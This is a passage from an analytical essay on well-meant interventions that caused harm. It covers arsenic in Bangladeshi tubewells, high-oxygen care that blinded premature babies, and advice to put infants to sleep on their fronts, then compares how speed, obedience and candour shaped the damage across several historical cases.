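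Nobody knows whether the wells deserve a tenth of the credit. The early Matlab studies suggest they might not, but the Barisal study suggests they deserve much more, since even a quarter of the effect it found would mean 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 children. The wells have probably prevented more deaths than they have caused.

UNICEF and the government could have provided clean water with far fewer deaths from arsenic if they had tested each well when they drilled it. Nearly two-thirds of the samples in the 1998 survey were within the national arsenic limit, so most families could have had clean water without the arsenic.

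### Faster drilling, faster switching and earlier tests

Faster drilling would have exposed more people before anyone knew of the danger. The delay in detection depended mainly on how long arsenic takes to damage the skin, and that time does not shorten when more people drink it. By 1980, three years before Saha's first diagnosis, about half the population was already drinking tubewell water. If drillers had reached the other half by then, those people would have swallowed arsenic for longer but also stopped drinking pond water sooner.

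A halt to drilling after 1993 would have protected few people, because nearly all of rural Bangladesh was already drinking tubewell water by 1991. More than two-thirds of the wells in use in 2000 were sunk by families after 1991, but most of these replaced old wells or saved somebody a walk to a neighbour's pump.

Obedience had little to do with the spread of the wells. UNICEF did not command the families who paid for their own wells and could not have made them stop. Obedience mattered more later, when contaminated wells were painted red. Most people whose wells were marked stopped using them. Some refused because they thought pond water would be worse, and they may well have been right if they had small children and no other clean water.

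Buchmann and colleagues suggest letting at least young children drink from shallow wells where there is no equally clean alternative. But arsenic may harm children too. According to *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*, young men in places with unsafe wells who did not report an arsenic-free source had on average half a year less schooling. Other differences between places could explain some of this gap.

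Abandoning contaminated wells faster would have helped families with a safe well nearby and harmed those whose only alternative was a pond. In one study, 88 per cent of contaminated wells were within 100 metres of an uncontaminated one, but people needed test results to know which was which. By early 2000, testers had reached only about 3 per cent of the country's wells. Caldwell and colleagues argued that completing the tests was more urgent than moving people to new sources. Smith and colleagues likewise advised looking for safe tubewells nearby, and closing the worst wells once people had a temporary replacement.

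Testing a few wells for arsenic in the 1970s would have helped most. If 35 per cent of wells were above the limit, as in the 1998 survey, the chance that ten wells picked at random would all pass is about 1.3 per cent (0.65^10). The real chance of missing the problem might have been higher, because older wells tend to contain more arsenic and levels may rise with use. But even if only 10 per cent of new wells had been above the limit, a random sample of 50 would have missed them all only about one time in 200.

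## Medical practice that harmed infants: oxygen and front sleeping

In the 1940s, doctors began giving premature babies high concentrations of oxygen to protect their brains. The oxygen blinded about 10,000 of them in little more than a decade. From the mid-1950s, baby books advised parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts, and tens of thousands died who would probably have lived if they had slept on their backs.

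Fear and money explain much less here than in China's grain collection or the sale of leaded gasoline. The nurses and parents followed experts who believed their own advice. Air-Shields, which made the Isolette incubator, had a product to protect, but on the day it heard the evidence that oxygen was causing blindness, its president wrote to every hospital with an Isolette. He recommended removing a small float that stopped outside air from diluting the oxygen. This account comes from *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a book on the Neonatology on the Web site by William Silverman, a paediatrician who took part in the research.

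### Why doctors gave more oxygen

Since about 1900, doctors had given oxygen to premature babies who stopped breathing and turned blue. In 1942, two studies gave them a reason to treat babies who looked well. Researchers in Detroit put 28 healthy premature babies in air containing 70 per cent oxygen (ordinary air contains 21 per cent), and 23 began to breathe more regularly. The researchers wrote that they had no proof that regular breathing was better for a baby. The other study found that premature babies could have little oxygen in their blood without turning blue. Doctors reasoned that a hidden shortage might be causing brain damage, and that giving every premature baby extra oxygen would prevent it.

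After the war, manufacturers built incubators that could hold high concentrations of oxygen. In England, the new National Health Service paid for equipment and gas that hospitals could not previously afford. Some babies spent weeks in more than 70 per cent oxygen, according to *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the disease.

### How oxygen damaged the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Blood vessels spread across it in the later months of pregnancy, drawn towards tissue that needs oxygen, and in a baby born two months early they have not reached its edges. If the baby then breathes concentrated oxygen, the growing vessels narrow and wither. When the baby returns to ordinary air, the retina has too few vessels to supply it. New ones grow in a tangle and can break through into the clear jelly that fills the eye. The abnormal growth usually subsides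 by itself, but in a minority of babies the vessels bleed and form scar tissue, which can pull the retina off the back of the eye.

Norman Ashton, a London eye researcher, showed this process in newborn kittens, whose retinas are about as developed as a human baby's at seven months of pregnancy. Four days in 75 to 80 per cent oxygen destroyed the growing vessels. Too much oxygen had caused a later shortage, which helps explain why experts disagreed about whether babies were getting too much or too little. One ophthalmologist in Illinois put babies with early signs of the disease back into high oxygen and reported that their eyes recovered.

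### False leads

Stewart Clifford, a Boston paediatrician, saw the first two recognised cases in 1941. Researchers later proposed more than 50 causes. Comparing hospitals did not settle whether oxygen was to blame. In Melbourne, 19 per cent of babies developed the disease at a hospital that used oxygen freely, and 7 per cent at two that used less. But a Paris clinic found permanent scarring in 6 per cent of babies who had received a lot of oxygen and 8 per cent of those who had received little. A large nursery in New Orleans gave oxygen for weeks and found no cases among 96 children. Neonatology on the Web suggests that the nursery's primitive incubators let most of the gas escape.

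In *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia*, Silverman described how easily doctors could be fooled. He and his colleagues in New York gave the hormone ACTH to 31 babies with early signs of the disease, and 25 went home with normal eyes. At another hospital, six of seven untreated babies went blind. ACTH looked like a cure until the doctors ran a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. About a third of the babies given ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of the others, and more of the ACTH group died. Three-quarters of babies with early signs recover without treatment, so the 25 recoveries among the first 31 babies were little more than would be expected without ACTH.

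Arnall Patz, a young eye doctor in Washington, began the first controlled trial of oxygen. Reviewers of his grant application feared that the trial would kill babies. Some older nurses feared the same, and at night they secretly turned on the oxygen for babies who were not supposed to have it. Even so, 7 of the 28 babies in the high-oxygen group developed severe disease and none of the 37 in the low-oxygen group did, according to Neonatology on the Web. The nurses' disobedience would have made the two groups more alike, and it could have hidden the harm if they had done this for more babies.

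### The trial of 1953–54

When American specialists met in early 1953, a minority thought the case against oxygen was already so strong that another trial would be immoral. Others feared that restricting oxygen would cause deaths and brain damage. The trial's planners tried to limit the risks of both giving and restricting oxygen.

Eighteen hospitals enrolled 786 babies who weighed 1.5 kilograms or less and had survived for 48 hours. For the first three months, the trial randomly assigned one baby in three to routine care, which meant more than 50 per cent oxygen for 28 days. The others got oxygen only when a doctor thought they needed it, and never more than 50 per cent. The organisers checked deaths every week and saw no clear difference after three months, so they gave all later babies the restricted treatment, which meant that only 68 babies received routine oxygen.

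| | Routine oxygen | Restricted oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Babies enrolled | 68 | 718 |
| Died by 40 days of age | 15 (22%) | 151 (21%) |
| Survivors with adequate eye examinations | 53 | 533 |
| Scarring eye disease | 12 (23%) | 35 (7%) |

Most of the babies in the right-hand column joined after random assignment had ended, so something besides oxygen use might have changed in the meantime. But the difference between the columns is large and agrees with Patz's result. The organisers announced the finding in September 1954, hospitals cut back on oxygen within a year, and the epidemic ended.

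### The correction goes too far

Health departments across the United States told hospitals to keep oxygen below 40 per cent. The trial had not found a safe concentration, and its lead researcher, Everett Kinsey, objected that the length of exposure mattered more. A New York City committee had wanted an exception for babies struggling to breathe, but the memorandum sent to hospitals left it out. Lawsuits over blinded children gave doctors another reason to stay under the limit.

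The trial had also not tested oxygen restriction in the first two days of life, when premature babies are most likely to die from lack of oxygen. The planners had left those days out partly because early deaths would not help them study the eye and partly to reassure the nurses. In the same year, 634 other babies of that weight died in the participating hospitals before they were 48 hours old, accounting for four-fifths of all the deaths. Harry Gordon, a paediatrician, pointed out in 1957 that this made the reassuring death rates misleading, but few doctors took notice.

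Signs that restricting oxygen did harm appeared slowly. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, 8 per cent of premature babies died in their first week in 1944–48 and 13 per cent in 1954–58, after the restrictions. In England, Alison McDonald found that among children born before 31 weeks, those who had received oxygen for longer had more eye disease but less spastic diplegia, a form of cerebral palsy that mainly affects the legs. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences in how sick or small the babies were could have distorted the results. In the 1960s, doctors began to measure oxygen in small blood samples. They found that many babies with lung disease had too little oxygen in their blood when breathing 40 per cent oxygen, and gradually relaxed the limit.

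In 1973 the physiologist Kenneth Cross tried to count the deaths. The death rate on the day of birth in England and Wales had been falling smoothly until the restrictions began, then stalled. Cross compared the actual deaths with the number he would have expected if the fall had continued, and found something over 700 extra a year. Blindness had fallen by about 50 cases a year. He concluded that each baby whose sight doctors had saved "may have cost some 16 deaths", in words that Neonatology on the Web quotes. (The rounded figures give about 14.)

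The estimate assumes that deaths would have kept falling at the same rate, but influenza and two antibiotics that turned out to be dangerous to newborns also killed babies in those years. *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia* (Bolton and Cross, 1974) partly answered this objection by reporting that in New York the fall had stalled only among low-birth-weight babies, as one would expect if they were short of oxygen. But the antibiotics were also most dangerous to premature babies. The restrictions probably caused many deaths, as the campaign against contaminated tubewells may have done in Bangladesh, but the ratio of sixteen to one is too uncertain to rely on.

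### What modern trials found

*Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018) combined five randomised trials of 4,965 babies born before 28 weeks. Nurses adjusted the oxygen to keep the monitor's reading of saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying, between 88 and 92 per cent. The trial researchers had altered the monitors to read three points too high or too low. Half the babies therefore had a true target of 85 to 89 per cent and half 91 to 95 per cent, and the nurses could not tell which target a baby had.

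In the lower-oxygen group, 19.9 per cent of babies died, compared with 17.1 per cent in the higher-oxygen group. That is one extra death for every 36 babies, with a margin of error from about one in 20 to one in 170. Fewer babies in the lower group needed treatment for eye disease (10.9 per cent against 14.9), but more had a severe bowel disease. Severe visual impairment was about equally common in both groups, presumably because doctors can now treat the eye before the retina detaches. The planned main result, which counted death and major disability together, showed no clear difference between the groups.

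These trials cannot confirm Cross's figure, because both groups had far closer monitoring than babies in the 1950s. But they make it more believable that restricting oxygen killed some of those 1950s babies. International bodies now recommend a target of 90 to 95 per cent, according to *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*.

Doctors still do not know how much oxygen to give babies in the first minutes after birth. In 2024, Healio's *Initial high oxygen concentration may reduce mortality in very preterm infants* reported a study suggesting that starting with a high concentration might save lives. The following year, in *Targeted Oxygen for Initial Resuscitation of Preterm Infants*, Oei, Kirby and colleagues found no difference in death or brain injury between babies started on 60 per cent oxygen (46.9 per cent) and those started on 30 per cent (47.8 per cent). They suggested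 further trials of higher concentrations.

### The advice to sleep on the front

In 1944 Harold Abramson, a New York pathologist, noticed that two-thirds of babies who had apparently smothered were lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. New York State's health department began advising parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The next year a paediatrician, Paul Woolley, covered babies' faces with blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that the oxygen they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also complained that talk of suffocation made grieving parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended.

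Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced later advice on sleeping position through 83 books and pamphlets on infant care. From 1954 to 1988, many of them recommended front sleeping. Benjamin Spock, who wrote the best known, *Baby and Child Care*, recommended back sleeping in 1955 and front sleeping in 1956. In 1958 he explained that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. Other writers said that front sleeping relieved wind or made breathing easier.

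Spock was right that sleeping on the back can flatten a baby's head, though the flattening is usually harmless. His fear of choking was reasonable but untested, and later studies did not support it. Babies also sleep longer on their fronts, which must have made the advice seem to work. Gilbert and colleagues think this is probably because the position makes them harder to rouse and weakens their control of breathing and circulation, so the longer sleep may have been part of the danger.

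### What doctors could have known by 1970

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. Gilbert and colleagues combined 40 studies that compared babies who died of SIDS with healthy babies. Two of them, one from London and one from Northern Ireland, were in print by 1970. In those two studies combined, the odds of death were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs.

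The margin of error ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the danger could have been slight or very large. One of the two investigators doubted his own result because it depended on whether he used the baby's usual sleeping position or the position in which the parents had found the baby. The 1970 evidence warranted a larger study but probably wasn't enough to settle the question. No other study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several researchers had collected the data in the meantime and not published them. British experts attributed the rise in cot deaths to doctors relabelling deaths they had once blamed on lung disease.

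Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 more in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia. They assumed that the death rate would otherwise have been 0.6 per 1,000 births throughout, as it was just after the advice changed. They acknowledge that this method is crude. The estimate may be too high, because it attributes the whole improvement to sleeping position and a warning in 1970 would not have reached every parent at once, but even half the total would be about 30,000 babies.

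### The fall in deaths

In 1990 researchers in Avon, England, reported that 93 per cent of babies who had died of SIDS slept on their fronts, compared with 58 per cent of healthy babies. Britain launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign the next year, and other countries ran similar ones. Britain's SIDS rate fell from 2 deaths per 1,000 births in 1989 to 0.68 after the Avon study and 0.5 in the decade after the campaign, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). It is now about 0.3. In many countries the rate fell by 50 to 70 per cent.

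Changes in sleeping position could explain most or all of the first British drop in deaths, which was 66 per cent. If 58 per cent of babies slept on their fronts, this tripled their risk, and all of them moved to their backs, deaths would fall by 54 per cent, or four-fifths of the actual drop. If front sleeping made death seven times as likely, as studies after the campaigns suggest, deaths would fall by 78 per cent, more than the actual drop.

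Other causes probably contributed. The later fall from 0.5 to 0.3 came after most parents had already changed their infants' sleeping position, and some of the decline in SIDS may have come from recording the same deaths under other causes. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) lists "diagnostic coding shifts" among its subjects.

When advice turned against front sleeping, many experts at first mistakenly accepted side sleeping as an alternative, but it carries about a third more risk than back sleeping. The American Academy of Pediatrics dropped side sleeping from its advice in 1996.

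### The same obedience, before and after

Parents changed their habits quickly. In Avon, the share of healthy babies sleeping on their fronts fell from 58 per cent to 28 per cent after local publicity, and by 1993–95 it was 3 per cent in three English regions. Gilbert and colleagues' estimate implies about 600 avoidable deaths a year in England and Wales, so hundreds more babies would have died for each year that parents delayed. But parents had also been following expert advice when they put their babies to sleep on their fronts.

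Families who ignored the old advice protected their babies by chance. Gilbert and colleagues think these families were more often poor or otherwise at high risk of cot death, while families who followed health advice tended to be at low risk. When the advice changed, families who still ignored it missed the benefit. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a fifth of American mothers still do not put young babies on their backs.

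This pattern also hid the harm. Suppose that among babies who sleep on their backs, 1 in 1,000 dies in careful families and 3 in 1,000 in high-risk families, and that front sleeping triples the risk for everyone. If only the careful families follow advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, 3 babies in 1,000 die in both groups, and a researcher comparing them sees no danger. If the advice is then reversed, the careful families' rate drops to 1, while the rate in high-risk families that have taken up front sleeping is 9. The real studies show a weaker version of this effect. Front sleeping appeared to multiply the odds of death by about 3 before the advice changed and by about 7 afterwards. Parents of babies who died may also have been reluctant to admit using a position that experts had condemned, which would have widened the later gap.

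Similarly, night nurses in Washington who turned on the oxygen against instructions in 1951 put babies at risk of blindness. Five years later, a nurse who broke the rule limiting oxygen to 40 per cent might have saved the life of a baby who could not breathe. Nurses could have had the same reason for disobeying both times, even though the first instruction was sensible and the second was dangerous.

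### What a trial limits and what it costs

A randomised trial limits how many people get a treatment, however enthusiastic its supporters are. The organisers set the number in advance, compare those people with similar people who go without, and watch for harm. Enrolment stopped early in two of the five modern oxygen trials when an interim analysis showed more deaths among babies assigned to the lower oxygen target. Random assignment also prevents careful families from skewing the comparison, because chance determines which advice each family gets.

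If the treatment works, people outside the trial lose by waiting for it. For example, if a condition affects 10,000 babies a year, a two-year trial that gives a new treatment to 500 babies leaves the other 19,500 without it. If the treatment would save 5 babies in every 100, 975 babies die because of the wait. If it kills 5 in every 100, and doctors would otherwise take 12 years to find out, it kills 25 babies in the trial instead of 6,000 in general use.

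On those figures, doctors should want a trial unless they are at least 86 per cent sure that the treatment works. The case for a trial therefore depends on how often new treatments prove better than old ones, and on how long the harm would otherwise stay hidden. If doctors would notice the harm within two years without a trial, running one saves 975 lives if the treatment is bad and loses 975 if it is good.

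The 1953 trial's organisers released no results for almost 15 months. At the epidemic's average rate, roughly 1,000 more babies would have gone blind in that time, though some hospitals had already cut back on oxygen. Restricting oxygen sooner would have saved some babies' sight, but it would also have started killing others sooner. A trial measures only the outcomes its planners choose, and this one was not designed to detect deaths in the first two days of life.

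A trial in 1942, before hospitals adopted routine oxygen, might have prevented most of the epidemic, though it would have had to follow the babies for several months to find the eye disease. Even decades later, the rules discouraged such trials. In 1980 the paediatrician Richard Day repeated a complaint that a doctor could give a new drug to every patient but needed permission from a series of authorities to give it to a random half, according to Neonatology on the Web.

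Gilbert and colleagues found no randomised trial of sleeping position. A trial would have been unethical once the danger was clear, but in 1956 Spock's old advice and his new advice both had respectable supporters. If 1 baby in 1,000 died sleeping on its back and 3 in 1,000 on its front, a trial with about 8,000 babies in each group would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, provided parents kept to the assigned position. Those 16,000 babies would have been less than 3 per cent of a year's births in England and Wales. About 16 more babies would have died in the front-sleeping group than in the back-sleeping group.

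## What caused the failures, and what speed and obedience would have changed

The table below compares the main cases. The last three columns show how more speed, compliance or candour would probably have affected the total harm if nothing else had changed.

| Case | Goal | Main cause | Warning | Detection lag | Could people undo it? | More speed | More compliance | More candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
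| Leaded gasoline | Stop engine knock | Sale without experiments | Before the first sale | About 50 years | Sales yes, lost IQ no | Little change for the public | Worse | Better, if the public heard |
| Aral Sea | Grow more cotton | Planners valued cotton above the sea | Clear for the sea, weak for the dust | None for the sea, 15 years or more for the dust | Partly, in the north | Sooner, not larger | Slightly worse | Slightly better |
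| Sparrow campaign | Save grain | Planners overlooked the insects sparrows ate | Before the killing | About 2 years | Birds yes, deaths no | Worse | Worse | Slightly better |
| Close planting and deep ploughing | Bigger harvests | False theory, no fair trials | Doubters mostly silent | One harvest | Within some years | Much worse | Much worse | Much better |
| Grain collection | Feed cities, pay for industry | Quotas from old and false figures | July 1959 | 1 to 2 years | Quotas yes, deaths no | Worse, except for relief | Worse | Much better before July 1959 |
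| Cane toads | Protect sugar cane | No test on beetles or predators | Some before release, more after | 12 years for the failure, 40 for the wildlife | No | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Tubewells | Safe water | No test for arsenic | None at first, several from the 1980s | About 20 years | Wells yes, cancers no | Mixed | Mixed | Better from the 1980s |
| Oxygen for premature babies | Prevent brain damage | Routine use before any trial | Late and disputed | About 12 years | Practice yes, blindness no | Worse, then mixed | Depends on the rule | Little change |
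| Front sleeping | Prevent choking | Untested advice | Weak evidence by 1970 | About 35 years | Advice yes, deaths no | Worse, then better | Worse, then better | Better after 1970 |

Only the toads kept spreading after people stopped releasing them. In the other eight cases, people could have stopped, or at least cut back, long before they did. Much of the damage came from continuing, so it matters why people didn't discover the harm sooner and why they continued once they knew.

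### Missing knowledge and overruled warnings

UNICEF did not know about the arsenic when it began sinking wells in Bangladesh, and the doctors who gave babies more oxygen in 1942 did not know it could blind them. Their subordinates did not know either, so even braver ones could not have warned them, and only testing could have revealed the harm.

General Motors and Mao were warned but went ahead. The scientists who warned them asked for more research but couldn't make anyone wait for it. In the case of grain collection, Peng Dehuai lost his post over a private letter. Few people objected to close planting, because most who doubted the new methods kept quiet.

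The Aral Sea, the cane toad and front sleeping are mixed cases. Soviet planners knew they would lose the sea but badly underestimated the dust. A newspaper had pointed out the problem with the beetles before the sugar bureau released its toads, but Froggatt's warning came afterwards. By 1970 two studies had linked front sleeping to cot death, but the evidence was too weak to settle the question. In the case of the tubewells, nobody had the relevant knowledge in 1972, but by the late 1980s officials were ignoring people who did.

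Hindsight makes some warnings look more decisive than they were. When specialists met in 1953, some feared that oxygen was blinding babies and others feared that restricting it would kill them. Both groups were probably right. The stronger criticism of GM and the sugar bureau is that they didn't check the warnings, though they could have done so easily.

### Merton's sources of error

Of Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences, ignorance fits the tubewells and the early use of oxygen, error fits the cane toads and the sparrow campaign, and the "imperious immediacy of interest" fits leaded gasoline. Basic values explain less. Soviet planners regarded unused river water as a waste, but they had also predicted what would happen to the Aral Sea, whereas Merton was describing people who do not consider the consequences.

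During the Great Leap, China's leaders helped to cause a grain shortage by planning for a surplus. They cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, according to Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*.

Merton's list is easier to apply to one person's reasoning than to a government in which one office knows what another does not. Fan and colleagues write that Xue Muqiao, a former head of China's statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever figures pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked for them.

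### Where Scott's account fits

The political scientist James Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, looked for the causes in how governments work. He argued that the worst disasters of state planning require four things together:

- officials who reduce nature and society to simple records that they can count and control
- great confidence that science and technical planning can redesign people's lives, which Scott calls "high modernism"
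- an authoritarian state that can force the plan through
- a society too weak to resist.

Scott illustrates simplified knowledge with the forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials saw a forest as a yearly yield of timber and overlooked the fodder, medicines, insects and birds. To fit this view, foresters replaced the old mixture of trees with trees of one species and age. The new forests were profitable for about a century, but then the soil deteriorated and the trees fell to storms and pests. China's planners made a similar mistake when they judged sparrows only by the grain the birds ate.

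All four elements were present in the Great Leap Forward, one of Scott's examples, and around the Aral Sea. Soviet planners compared the value of cotton with that of fish because both had prices, and the fishermen could not stop them.

Leaded gasoline fits Scott's account poorly. He says that companies also simplify, though for them simplification must be profitable. But the United States in 1925 had a free press, trade unions, independent professors and cities that banned the fuel, and GM still won. So great harm can happen without the last two of Scott's four elements if a product is profitable, its damage is hard to see and no official has the power to stop its sale. This doesn't refute Scott, who claims only that the four elements are necessary for disasters of state planning.

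Infant care is a more serious problem for Scott's argument that planners should rely more on the practical knowledge of people on the spot. Older nurses had learned from experience that a struggling baby needs oxygen, and parents could see that babies slept longer on their fronts. In both cases experience supported the harmful practice. Researchers found the harm with statistics, which reduce each baby to a few recorded facts. Villagers in Bangladesh could not taste arsenic, and the campaign against sparrows began with a complaint from farmers. Practical knowledge is most useful when the harm shows within a season, as in a wheat field, and much less useful when the harm is rare or takes ten years to appear.

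The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, praised James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* but thought its main argument was Friedrich Hayek's. Hayek held that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, so those people should make the decisions. Scott insists that his book is not a case for free markets, and several of these disasters support him. Motorists chose to buy leaded gasoline, and Bangladeshi families bought most of the tubewells themselves.

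Another critic thinks Scott blames the wrong elements. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list to an explanation of wildfires that mentions undergrowth, drought and wind alongside a committed arsonist, who stands for the authoritarian state. This is persuasive for the Great Leap, because most modern governments keep simplified records and trust experts without starving anyone, and Scott himself says ambitious planning can lead to useful reform where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens. But the objection does not help explain leaded gasoline or front sleeping, where no authoritarian state was to blame.

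Researchers have tried to test whether a stronger society protected people during the famine. *Clans and Calamity* (Cao, Xu and Zhang, 2020) found that death rates rose less in counties with more clans, the extended family groups that organised much of village life. He and Wu found the same pattern when they used the number of old family genealogies to control for clan strength. But *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* found higher death rates where clans were stronger, even though it also used genealogies as one of its measures. The evidence from the famine therefore does not clearly support this part of Scott's account.

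### Speed

Faster execution increases the harm when people would take just as long to notice it, as with deep ploughing and putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Speed matters little when something other than human effort determines the final damage, as with the toads and the Aral Sea.

Some plans would have failed even if carried out slowly. In the 1970s Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved millions of peasants into planned villages. Some of the villages were on poor soil or too far from the fields for people to guard their crops. Scott agrees that the rush made the resettlement crueller, but argues that more time would not have saved the plan, because no government office could have collected everything the peasants knew about their land. But a slower programme would have moved fewer people before its failure became obvious.

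Speed helps once people know about the harm. By Fan and colleagues' estimates, which are at the low end, the famine killed about 10 million people in 1960 and about 2 million in 1961, after Beijing began large-scale relief. If relief had started a year earlier and worked equally well, it would have saved about 8 million lives. The true number might be lower, because some of the weakest people had already died by 1961, leaving fewer people at risk that year.

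A fast correction is itself a new intervention, and any harm it does also takes time to detect. After hospitals cut back on oxygen, nearly two decades passed before anyone estimated how many babies had died as a result.

Scott advises planners to take small steps, see what happens and prefer changes they can undo. This would have shown the harm of close planting within a season. It would have helped less with the arsenic, because a thousand wells would have looked as successful as a million for the first ten years.

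### Compliance

Obedience makes things worse when the plan is harmful as written, as the sparrow campaign and the grain quotas were. In Tanzania, peasants fled, smuggled and complied slowly. Scott thinks this made resettlement much less destructive than it would have been if carried out as planned, though he also credits the government's unwillingness to use Stalin's methods.

Obedience helps when the order is to stop a harmful practice, as when Chinese officials closed the canteens in 1961 and parents began putting babies to sleep on their backs. Obedience made little difference to the spread of tubewells.

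Disobedience protects people only if those who disobey can tell a bad order from a good one. A native county official could see that the crop had failed, but the night nurses in Washington didn't know that oxygen was damaging babies' retinas, so they broke a rule that would have protected the babies.

### Candour

Faster or more obedient execution helps when the plan is good and does harm when it is bad. More honest reporting can help in either case, because it lets the people in charge expand a plan that works and stop one that doesn't.

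Meng and colleagues blamed a large share of China's Great Famine on Beijing's inability to adjust grain quotas after a bad harvest. But Fan and colleagues found that from 1954 to 1962 Beijing generally took less from provinces whose harvests had fallen, except in 1959 and 1960. After floods in 1954, it cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent the province 0.45 million tons of grain. The news may have reached Beijing that time because floods are harder to hide than empty granaries. In 1958, all 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues had figures overstated their harvests, by between 13 per cent in Jilin and 308 per cent in Shandong.

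Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial leaders knew about the famine in 1959 and Beijing did not. They infer this from how each handled grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, while provincial leaders decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry peasants. In 1959 provincial leaders were already selling back more where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not ease its demands on those provinces until 1961.

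The comparison shows that Beijing failed to act, but not that its leaders were unaware of the famine. They might have known and put exports first. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, the historian Frank Dikötter says that Mao received many reports of the horror and pressed for more grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, similarly concludes from state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was "quickly evident and purposefully ignored".

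Both sides may be partly right. According to Fan and colleagues, a few officials did report grain shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had worsened. The leaders had enough warning to investigate, even if they did not know how many people were dying. In late 1960 Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which he could have done a year earlier.

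Honest reports therefore do little good if the principal ignores them, and a principal who punishes honesty soon gets less of it. The reports also have to reach someone with a reason to act, and GM had no such reason. Even honest people cannot report what nobody has found out. The officials who released the toads seem to have believed the toads would work, so more honest reports from them would have been equally wrong.

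### How strong the evidence is

The Great Leap is the only case in which researchers have compared places where officials complied more with places where they complied less. In two observational studies, He and Wu's on purges and Hu and colleagues' on native leaders, more people died where officials had stronger reasons to please their superiors than to protect local people.

The evidence on candour is weaker, because Fan and colleagues had to infer what leaders knew from the leaders' actions. The best evidence on the speed of correction is the fall in cot deaths after the advice changed. Nobody has compared places that started the same harmful plan at different speeds in any of these cases.

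The remaining counterfactuals are inferences from how the harm arose, and some are much more certain than others. The Aral Sea's water balance implies that building the canals faster would not have made the sea permanently smaller. It also implies that meeting the cotton quotas in full would have used more water, though the amount depends on how much of the reported cotton officials had invented. We can only guess whether Moscow would have changed its plans after reading honest harvest figures, or whether the sugar bureau would have kept its toads caged if a few snakes had died from eating them, because both depend on how people would have reacted.

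### Obedience without fear

The most serious objection to using the Great Leap as evidence about obedience is that many of its officials took too much grain and lied about the harvest out of fear. A willing and truthful official would have carried out orders but reported the harvest accurately. On this view, the county studies measure the damage done by terror rather than obedience.

The objection is partly right. He and Wu found no sign that the purge increased turnover among county Party secretaries or changed where they came from. It seems to have made the same kind of people behave differently, as one would expect if fear was the cause. The deaths that followed from falsely reported harvests are therefore better evidence against making officials afraid than against having obedient ones.

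Removing fear would not necessarily have made officials honest. Tanzania's government was much less violent than China's, but its officials also competed to report impressive numbers. One said he had planned to resettle people selectively, but gave up and rushed because other regions were announcing that they had nearly finished. Kung (2014) argues in *The Emperor Strikes Back* that China's provincial leaders collected more grain because they hoped for a higher Party rank, though Hu and colleagues found fewer deaths where leaders could still be promoted.

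Obedience can do harm even when everyone is willing and truthful. Parents who followed Dr Spock's advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts did not fear him or lie to him. Many of the people who drove sparrows to exhaustion were volunteers, and they really did kill the birds. An honest official who delivered the original quota in full after a failed harvest would still have taken too much grain. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that Beijing would have lowered some of those quotas if it had learned the truth before the collectors took the grain.

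Hu and colleagues found that counties with native leaders also made smaller cuts to spending on social needs such as disaster relief. But it is unclear whether those leaders protected their people's grain by telling superiors the truth, as a willing and candid agent would, or by disobeying.

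## How far the cases can be generalised

The nine main cases all ended badly, so a government planning a vaccination campaign or an irrigation scheme cannot use them to estimate how likely its project is to fail. Forecasters can estimate that likelihood from the outcomes of similar projects, but they need to include the successes, which a list of disasters leaves out.

### Reference-class forecasting

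The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand, such as the plot of a new novel, from what they know about similar cases, such as how novels usually sell. They argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those details are thin and the record of similar cases is available. One result is the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite having missed earlier deadlines. If ten independent problems could each delay a building's opening, and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is about 35 per cent.

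They proposed starting from the average for a reference class of similar cases and then adjusting for what is special about the new one. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 10,000 copies on average, and an editor who loves a manuscript expects it to sell 50,000. The best forecast is still 10,000 if the editor's enthusiasm has never predicted sales, and 50,000 if it has always predicted them perfectly. If the enthusiasm deserves a quarter of the weight, the forecast is 20,000.

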